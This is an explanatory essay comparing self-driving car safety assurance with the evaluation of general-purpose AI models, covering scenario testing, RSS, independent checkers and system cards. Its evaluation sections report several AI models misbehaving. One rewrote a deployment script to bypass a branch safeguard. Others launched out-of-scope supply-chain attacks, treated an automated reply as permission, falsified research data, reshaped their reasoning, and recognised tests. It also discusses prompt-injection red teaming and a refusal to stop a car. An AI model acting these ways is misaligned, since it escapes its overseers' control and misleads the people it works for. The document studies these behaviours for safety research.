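| 7 m | Avoids the car, 1.65 m left | Hits it at 19 km/h | Pass |
| 5 m | Hits the car at 7 km/h | Hits it at 20 km/h | Pass, despite the crash |

The company might not be satisfied with the last row and could add a limit on impact speed, because speed largely determines how badly people are hurt. Either way, the criterion concerns a physical event that everyone agrees is harmful.

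Developers run most concrete scenarios in simulation and repeat a few on a track, often with a soft dummy car, to check the simulator's accuracy. If the taxi brakes at only 5 m/s² on the wet track, it needs a gap of 5.86 m rather than the simulated 5.35 m, so every simulated pass with a gap between those distances was false. A simulator too inaccurate to rule out failures can still find some. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which a crude simulation revealed bugs in a robot's navigation.

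Testers choose hard cases, which makes the failure rate higher in tests than on the road. Suppose the taxi crashes in 20% of cut-ins with gaps under 6 m and in no others, and that these gaps make up half of the simulated cut-ins but only one in 10,000 of those in recorded driving. Its failure rate in the test is 10%. Weighted by real frequency, the rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins, 5,000 times lower. The company can test where failures are likely and still estimate the rate on the road, provided it knows how often each gap occurs there.

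### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The examples are also invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a cut-in at 10 m | Area 2: a cut-in at 5.5 m on the wet track |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd vehicle that nobody has tested but the taxi would avoid | Area 3: a lorry whose polished tank hides it from the taxi's cameras, before anyone has thought of it |

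A scenario library is meant to shrink areas 2 and 3. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers use verification to find the boundary in area 2 where the system goes from failing to coping, and validation to search for scenarios in area 3. In validation, they look for triggering conditions, which are combinations of parameters that expose a weakness in the system's performance. When they find one, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. They can improve the system until the scenario belongs in area 1, or restrict the ODD to exclude it. The standard requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but does not require either unsafe area to be empty.

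Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, but recorded driving gives some idea of how much is still unknown. A method that I. J. Good developed from work by Alan Turing estimates the probability that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of events seen. If 100,000 recorded encounters include 20 kinds that occurred once, about 0.02% of future encounters will be of a new kind. A fleet the size of Waymo's, which drives nearly four million miles a week, would meet about 800 of these weekly if it had one encounter per mile. Most would presumably be harmless. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into kinds.

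Random simulation searches area 3 inefficiently because dangerous combinations are rare. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that is a hazard only if other obstacles are in particular places. In their framework, a language model writes scenarios from the system's requirements and a description of its environment. A second model criticises each scenario, and a simulator runs the revised version. If the measurements suggest an edge case, a rare situation at the boundary of the ODD, the framework generates similar scenarios. Otherwise it tries something new. It then groups the results to identify the triggering conditions. Hodge and colleagues report that the framework found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods, though it can find only what the language model can describe and the simulator can represent.

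### What a coverage claim covers

A developer with a large scenario library would like to claim that it covers the ODD. ISO 34502 (2022) provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation that derives critical scenarios from things that can disturb perception, traffic or vehicle control. Safety Pool, a shared database led from the University of Warwick, lets organisations exchange scenarios so that they don't each have to discover the same ones. Neither the standard nor the database can guarantee that a library is complete. Hodge and colleagues say that SACE, a methodology for assuring autonomous systems, encourages testing for scenario coverage but gives little guidance on how to do it.

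Five parameters with ten bands each make 100,000 combinations. A company could test one concrete scenario in each and report 100% coverage. But in the cut-in example, the lowest of the ten bands for the gap runs from 3 to 6.7 m. A simulated test at 6 m would pass and count as covering that band, although the taxi hits the other car at 5 m. Finer bands would help, but a coverage figure, like an ODD, accounts only for the parameters on its list.

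In 2021 Waymo published a study that used real fatal crashes instead of invented scenarios. Its engineers reconstructed 72 crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. When the software could take either driver's place, they simulated both cases, for a total of 91 simulations.

| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
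|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | – | – |
| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The 52 successes mostly reflect lawful driving, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights rarely starts such a crash. The 39 response cases are a harder test of the system. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle struck the simulated Waymo from behind, which is also the kind of crash Waymo's real taxis have reduced least.

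The study used crashes from one place over ten years, so its mix of scenarios reflects how people died there, which a library of experts' ideas would not. Because human drivers had all of these crashes, the study could not include one that only a driverless car would cause, such as driving into a closed construction zone because the software misread the cones. Waymo also tested its own software in its own simulator. The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the fatal crashes that human drivers already have, but it provides hardly any evidence about new kinds of crashes.

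### How developers evaluate models

McDermid and colleagues list four usual ways to evaluate general-purpose models: benchmarks meant to resemble real tasks, expert red teaming, controlled field tests, and assessment of long-term effects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, relies mainly on benchmarks, red teaming, and simulations of the model in use. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

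A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and Sol scored 60.5. Longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The benchmark can show that Astra gives better answers than Sol, but not how many of Astra's answers would injure someone with kidney disease, because the score combines serious and minor shortcomings.

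OpenAI's red teaming uses automated attackers as well as people. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks that place malicious instructions in text an agent reads, such as a web page. When attackers had 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

A fixed set of attacks can also favour newer models. OpenAI built one set from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models and acknowledges that this lowers those models' scores. OpenAI used an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data for half of the prompts, to check that Astra had learned more than the attacks it was trained on.

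In an automated audit, an auditor model invents situations and plays the user and the environment for the model being tested. Anthropic released a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction called a seed, and the auditor turns it into a long interaction, with simulated files and tools if necessary. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A third model then scores the transcript.

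A seed resembles a functional scenario and the finished transcript a concrete one, but an audit has no equivalent of the logical level. The auditor makes up the details as it goes instead of drawing them from stated ranges, so nobody can say which part of a range it has covered. The framework by Hodge and colleagues also uses language models to generate scenarios, but it measures the outcome in a simulator, whereas an audit relies on a score assigned by another model.

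**Replaying real tasks.** OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and Sol each continue it while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor checked for misaligned behaviour and rated it from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

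Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). The Poisson intervals, about 0.04–0.09% and 0.11–0.17%, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a level 4 flag, so the formula for a clean record gives each an upper bound of about one such flag per 18,000 tasks.

In one case counted as level 3, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and tried again.

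The monitor is the weak point because it judged behaviour from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases of a certain length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Some of the fall in flags may therefore come from less revealing reasoning, but probably not all of it, because deleting files or changing a script also leaves traces in the model's actions.

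### What evaluations lack by comparison

Of OpenAI's safety tests, the replay comes closest to sampling cases as often as they occur in real use. Most of the company's other safety results cannot be weighted by real frequency. The company says it built its main set of difficult conversations around cases its models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Vehicle testers also choose hard cases, but they can often use driving records to convert the results into a rate on the road.

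A model company also has records of use in its users' conversations. It could use them to estimate how often people ask about painkiller doses, then weight the test results accordingly. This would work reasonably well for ordinary requests, but not for attacks, whose frequency can rise suddenly. Even for ordinary use, results from one group may not apply to another. OpenAI, for example, warns that its employees' coding tasks differ from those of outside customers.

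The lack of a domain is harder to make up for. The cut-in library has gaps, but its engineers can show which parts of a 3 to 40 m range they have tested. A set of 10,000 prompts about medicines has no such range. Dividing it by drug, age, illness and language would be worthwhile for a pharmacy's assistant, but for a general-purpose model the list of divisions would be endless, so no one could calculate what percentage the tests had covered.

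The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as a pass. OpenAI's primary measure in its difficult conversations is whether the response complies with its safety policies. An answer can comply with every policy and still give the woman with kidney disease a dangerous dose, whereas a collision is harmful regardless of the taxi company's policy. The level 3 definition is closer to a measure of harm because it is based on what the affected user would object to. But it still measures objection rather than injury, and a user who asks for help with a weapon would not object to getting it.

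### Deriving tests from hazards

Evaluators can get better pass criteria by starting with the harm and working back to the test. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use for aircraft, railways and automated vehicles. STPA treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts use it to look for interactions that are dangerous even when every component works as designed, so it suits the kind of problem that SOTIF covers. Mylius found that frontier developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but do not describe any systematic way of identifying hazards.

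STPA has four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to which process, and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask of each command whether it would be hazardous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each of these unsafe control actions could come about.

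Mylius applied this to a model that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. The control structure included the model, the software and people monitoring it, and the team able to shut it down. One unsafe control action was shutting the model down too late. A possible cause was commercial pressure to finish the work when security staff lacked the authority to insist on a shutdown. Another was that the model might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. Testing only the model's abilities would not reveal the pressure or the lack of authority, and whether the persuasion works depends on the reviewer as well as the model.

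The same questions can produce tests for the ibuprofen example. Here the command is the advice on how much to take.

| Way of failing | Unsafe control action | Test and pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model refuses to advise someone who has already taken too much | It directs every such user to a poison centre or emergency help |
| Wrong | It gives the usual dose to someone with kidney disease | It asks about the kidneys before giving any dose |
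| Badly timed | It gives the dose first and the warning after a page of text | The warning comes before the dose |
| Wrong duration | It forgets the kidney disease later in the conversation | It still applies the restriction 20 messages later |

Each criterion now has a stated link to an injury. The table also includes a dangerous refusal, which a test that counts only harmful answers would miss.

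The analysis does not estimate likelihoods, so it supplies criteria but no frequency weights. It also starts from a defined system and a list of losses. Mylius assumed an existing threat model with 18 hazards and followed one of them in detail. Repeating this for every use of a general-purpose model would face the same obstacle as Khlaaf's assessments, although parts of the control structure would be reusable. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot studied service reliability, and Mylius derived scenarios without running them as tests, so the benefit for model safety has not yet been shown.

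### When the system recognises the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software detected tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and only then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. In 2017 the European Union began to require on-road emissions tests as well as laboratory tests.

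Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a general-purpose model learns from vast amounts of text and may notice that a situation looks staged without anyone intending it to. In the Codex replay, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The figure for the original work was 0.76%, although that work came from a mixture of models. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 showed it in 27.7% of runs at the first setting.

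Apollo also found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons about its grading during an evaluation, the evaluation should be treated like one the model saw during training.

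One remedy is to exclude runs in which the model shows awareness of being tested. When OpenAI did this in the Codex replay, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the difference, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI reported still more signs of evaluation awareness in a later model, in a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

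The counterpart of an on-road test is monitoring the model in real use or building tests from real tasks, as OpenAI did. To check how realistic its replays were, OpenAI showed another model the original and replayed versions of a task and asked which was real. This judge chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, which is fairly close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart, but Astra might still recognize replays that the judge missed.

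Real-world testing solves the problem of recognisable tests better for exhaust emissions than for AI models. An inspector can measure a car's emissions on any street without making the road more dangerous. Developers cannot responsibly give a model a real opportunity to attack a hospital's computers, so to test for the most serious behaviour they still need simulations that the model might recognise.

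### A test of staying within scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether agents stay within their authorised scope, which is their closest equivalent to an ODD. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI placed models in simulations of difficult security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on. It then observed whether they attacked third-party software. AISI used Petri to run each seed five times, for up to 200 turns each time. All the targets were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, were switched off.

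GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 completed none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, Financial Express reports. AISI's results in OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, show a similar drop, from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. No published source explains why the rate was 12% there and 29.2% later. Neither rate is an estimate of how often Astra would do this for customers.

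Astra's failures differ from those of a taxi that leaves its ODD without detecting it. Astra considered the scope in its reasoning in every run of a subset chosen as likely to provoke the behaviour, and often went ahead anyway. A monitor that only checks whether an agent knows its limits would therefore have missed the problem. Astra frequently asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Asking would have been a good fallback if Astra had waited, but it sometimes treated an automated reply to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

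AISI says the main limitation is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence about how it would act on real systems. But AISI notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going out of scope.

OpenAI had also tested whether the models stayed within scope during difficult security exercises, again without safeguards. It planted a forbidden shortcut near tasks that were extremely hard or impossible. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra therefore looks far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be correct because the tests offered different opportunities to exceed the permitted scope. The ranking depends on the choice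 of scenario, although evaluators could combine the results into an overall comparison if they had an agreed domain and weights for how often each scenario occurs.

A later AISI paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that most of the models it tested sometimes took unsanctioned actions in such simulations, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. Some models that did not complete an attack reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while others mentioned practical obstacles. Both kinds of model would pass a test that counts only completed attacks, although a model held back by obstacles might go further once it becomes more capable.

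AISI based its September test on behaviour that models had already shown in real incidents, much as Waymo based its simulations on past crashes. In SOTIF's terms, the test covered area 2. Finding failures that no earlier model has shown, which AISI calls "an urgent and open technical question", would mean searching area 3.

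## Evidence from design: independent checkers and general-purpose models in bounded tasks

Tests can reveal failures in a learned component but cannot show that none remain. Engineers therefore often add an independent checker to a component they cannot fully assure. This simpler part blocks or overrides unsafe actions while the system runs. If the checker is reliable, the developer can argue from the design that certain accidents will not happen, whatever the learned component does.

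Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding a component with an independent checker when its results are hard to produce but easier to check. Driving through a busy junction requires a large neural network, for instance, but checking that the car has room to stop takes a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can read and prove correct. A checker also needs less information than the component it guards. A nuclear plant's protection system keeps the reactor core within safe limits using a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without modelling the core in detail.

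A checker also makes updates easier to assure. On a strict view, each software update restarts a fleet's count of safe miles. But a proof about the checker still holds after the company retrains the driving network, as long as every action still passes through the checker.

The company could instead separately build a second driving network and compare the two. Bloomfield and Rushby think this probably makes a system much safer but adds less to confidence in its safety, because nobody can assume that the two networks fail independently.

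### A rule for following distance

The best-known rules for such a checker in cars are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses the legal duty of reasonable care as formulas. It aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, rather than that it is never in one, which no car can guarantee. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if another car swerves into it.

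One of the RSS rules is not to hit anyone from behind. In the worst case it considers, the front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car is still accelerating when this happens, takes a moment to respond, and then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

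| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the two cars | To be found |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Weakest braking of the rear car after it responds | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

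The rear car covers 10 + 0.375 m while it responds, and its speed rises to 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m, so the gap must be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. At the driverless taxi's top speed of 50 km/h, the same values give a minimum gap of about 25 m.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time. After that, it must brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not move off.

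The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The car starts in a safe situation. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the required response restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision, and the same argument applies from there. The car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic.

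Other researchers have since checked the rules formally. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other in one lane. It assumes that a car must stop completely before switching between forward and reverse.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on the front car never braking harder than b_max. If b_max is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, a rear car that kept exactly the required gap could hit it at about 23 km/h. A higher b_max would cover more cases but require larger gaps. With no limit, the rear car would have to treat every moving car as stationary and stay 68 m behind, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

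The rear car must also be able to brake at b_min, which may be impossible on ice. The company therefore has to adjust the values for the road surface or exclude ice from the operational design domain (ODD).

The proof assumes the measured distances and speeds are correct. If the sensors overestimate the gap by 10%, the car could follow at 39 m instead of 43 m and hit the front car at about 20 km/h. If the sensors miss the front car, the checker can't check the gap.

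Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately. They want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate a target of one death per billion hours. If two subsystems fail independently, and each fails once in 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli found independence impractical to confirm at such low rates, and some conditions, such as heavy fog, can impair cameras and laser sensors at the same time.

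A proof also covers only the accidents its rules describe. The Waymo cars could have kept a safe distance from the vehicle in front and still entered closed freeway sections.

### Equivalent rules for tools, code and text

The following-distance rule relies on measurable quantities, known physics and the fact that stopping usually makes a car safe. For an agent that uses tools, being able to undo an action is the closest equivalent to having room to stop. A checker could block the deletion of a customer's records unless a verified backup exists, however good the agent's reasons seem. The agent can't take back an email after sending it, so sending email would need a different rule, such as asking a person first.

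Software can prove some properties of a program before anyone runs it, for instance that it never writes outside one folder. A checker suits this task because checking a proof about a program may be much easier than writing the program. But to prove that the program does what the customer wanted, someone must first state precisely what that is.

Text is the hardest output to check independently. A pharmacy's AI assistant could compare every dose it recommends with a table of maximum doses, but if a woman asking about ibuprofen has not mentioned her kidney disease, the assistant would use the wrong maximum. Most questions to a general chat product have no such table, and no physical law limits what readers do with the answers.

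In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent needs several checkers because the information needed to check it becomes available at different times. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

- Before the robot acts, a checker compares its plan with the instructions and policies, and rejects a plan that would have it enter during a rest period.
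- Once sensor data arrive, another checker decides whether conditions are inside the robot's ODD. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so it blocks that visit.
- While the robot moves, a third checker monitors and corrects how it carries out the plan.

This ODD includes permissions and privacy as well as physical conditions, which brings it close to an agent's authorised scope.

Each layer has a probability that its guarantee holds. If each of the three guarantees holds 99% of the time, all three hold together at least 97% of the time (1 − 3 × 0.01), even if their failures are related. An agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day could still have 300 failures a day, so the individual probabilities would have to be much higher. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities as an open problem because an agent's successive runs are not independent samples.

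Bensalem and colleagues also review existing checkers. AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline tasks. Both results concern rules that somebody had already written. On a broader benchmark of 16 agents, none scored above 60% for safety, and scores were much lower for what agents did (30.4%) than for what they wrote (68.4%). Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove three layers are necessary. Their third layer seems less relevant to an agent that only handles files and messages.

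### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general form of this approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI system and its surroundings could develop. A safety specification states the property the system must have. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, relative to the world model, that the system satisfies the specification.

RSS fits this pattern. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking, its specification forbids hitting the car in front, and its inductive proof serves as the verifier. RSS also shows that a world model can omit everything except the effects that matter to the specification. It should overestimate those effects when it cannot model them exactly.

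A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million whenever the model is right, but the model is wrong in 1% of situations. The overall bound is then about 1%. Most of the model for two cars in a lane comes from physics, but a model for a chat product would have to predict what people do with advice.

Some researchers hope to prove things about world models learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a symbolic summary of its surroundings alongside a predictive model, so that software can verify plans against the summary. In earlier work it cites, researchers could measure the error this simplification introduces. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do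 not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that Guaranteed Safe AI covers only three of their eight engineering steps: describing the environment, setting safety requirements and verifying the system. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps. They concede that the proposal may include these implicitly, but want each addressed explicitly.

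RSS is an example of what those steps add. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a simpler rule under which the rear car is always responsible for a rear-end collision, but rejected it because a car going uphill can roll backwards into the one behind. A verifier could have proved that a system followed the simpler rule, but it could not have shown that the rule was wrong.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme based on these ideas, Nora Ammann addresses part of this concern without mentioning the objection. She writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these carefully. The programme funds tools for eliciting requirements from the people concerned and for exposing edge cases and hidden assumptions. This is close to requirements validation, but it does not replace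 hazard analysis, which still requires knowing where the system will be used.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The programme has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

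In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million phase that would have funded a team to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

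The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to use AI to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system. The first round of this call closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions due on 30 November. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

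This work has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But the new focus also changes what the guarantees cover. A proof about a program written by a model holds however unreliable the model is, so the model's own safety matters less. Such a proof does not help with a model's answer about ibuprofen, because nobody has a complete specification for that answer.

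### General-purpose models inside vehicles

A general-purpose model should be easier to assure once it is part of a single-purpose product, because engineers then know its context of use. However, they usually did not make the model, which makes assurance harder. In *What's Your Context*, a conceptual review for a February 2026 safety symposium, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) examined existing methods from general-purpose AI research for engineers in this position, concentrating on closed-source models. They find that the development of such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a particular context. They divide the open problems into upstream and downstream ones.

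*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, June 2026) applies the same distinction to cars. It notes that a carmaker could previously require a supplier to document a purpose-built network from data collection to testing, but has little such control over a bought-in language model.

Researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice, to see what could go wrong. One program transcribes the driver's speech, a language model interprets it, and the system runs a command that acts on the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four models, with ten commands each for motorways, junctions and parking. They compared the models' chosen actions with those of a simple keyword rule.

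| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (model alone) | 105.07 s | 19 of 30 |

The agreement figures do not measure correctness. For example, the keyword rule and all four models chose a change to the left lane in response to "Please speed up".

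The delays rule out using these models for urgent decisions. With GPT-5.2's longest delay as the response time, the RSS formula requires a gap of 239 m instead of 43 m. Other commands could take even longer. If 30 commands all finish within 4.55 seconds, the developer can be 95% confident only that no more than about one in ten would exceed that time.

Some individual responses were more worrying. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. Refusing is often a safe fallback in a chat product but can be dangerous in a moving car. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the transcription was empty and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to move left. Ordinary software could prevent both failures by handling "stop" without the language model and rejecting empty transcriptions.

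Feakins and colleagues also tried to build a safety argument about delayed steering, covering slow responses and models that do not do what the driver intends. They found it incomplete, partly because it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the car industry's safety standards to AI, has only a few short sections on aligning a system with human values and intentions. The experiment shows that these failures can happen but not how often, and the refusal came from the oldest model. Newer models may also be faster, though a carmaker would still need a guaranteed limit on the delay.

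A model can also help to check a system without controlling it. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) studied whether vision-language models, which process images as well as text, could recognise ODD conditions. Most of the researchers work for Volkswagen. With a vision-language model that could do this, engineers could add a new condition by describing it in words instead of training another network.

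The researchers collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, weather and surface damage. They measured recall, the share of images for which the model named the labelled condition. When they gave GPT-4o a plain list of all the conditions, its recall was 0.40. It rose to 0.73 when they divided the task among five specialised prompts with detailed reasoning steps. With those prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 0.73, Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.67 and Molmo-72B reached 0.45.

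Ünal and colleagues judge a recall of 0.73 insufficient for a car that relies on the model alone to detect its ODD. In the earlier invented example, the taxis spend 2,000 hours outside their ODD. Missing 27% of those hours would leave 540 undetected, well above the roughly 200 at which the undetected hours would add no more crashes than driving inside the ODD. The comparison is rough because a car sees many images of the same scene, but the test images were also favourable, since they were mostly daytime scenes chosen to show each condition clearly.

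The models did better on a second dataset with broader, more familiar categories. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects in it, but 29% of its detections were false. False detections also matter because they can cause unnecessary stops, which are hazardous in dense traffic. Ünal and colleagues recommend using the models offline, where people can correct the mistakes, for example to check a route before the service opens.

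### A part assured before its use is known

ISO 26262 lets a supplier assure a "safety element out of context", such as the flat electric motor described earlier, before knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and conditions of use, shows that the part meets the requirements under those conditions, and documents the assumptions. The carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle.

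This is the closest automotive parallel to a general-purpose model, and McDermid and colleagues consider it similar in concept to model evaluations. They found even the motor hard to analyse because its possible uses vary so much. The same fault can have different effects in different layouts. A motor that brakes unexpectedly may slow the car in a straight line if it drives the whole rear axle, but pull it to one side if it drives a single wheel.

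A model's developer could still document some assumptions. It might state that customers must not use the model for tasks that require a reply within five seconds, or that they must check medical doses against an approved source. Talk2Drive would violate the first of these. But the list can cover only the uses and faults the developer has thought of.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers describe general types of deviation, such as worse performance when conditions differ from the training data. Engineers who build products could then work out what each deviation would mean in their own setting. For example, a model trained on French roads might encounter German signs of a different size or meaning. The engineers could ask whether a necessary action might be missing, an unwanted one might occur, or an action might be too strong or of the wrong kind. Engineers already ask similar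 questions about chemical plants. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative for general-purpose models because it is harder to say what behaviour the model is deviating from.

### When a model and its checker fail together

For open-ended text, the checker is often another model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of shared failure. In a common-mode failure, components fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables several components at nearly the same time.

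McDermid and colleagues expect two supposedly different models trained on the same data to have similar limitations. The same risk arises when a company adapts one underlying model both to do a task and to check it. McDermid and colleagues therefore doubt proposals to rely on an AI adviser's judgement to justify a frontier model's safety, unless the adviser is a different model with different training data.

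Suppose a medication assistant gives a wrong dose in 200 of 10,000 answers, and a second model checks every answer. The checker misses all the errors that it has also learned, and 5% of the others.

| Share of errors that both models have learned | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 105 |

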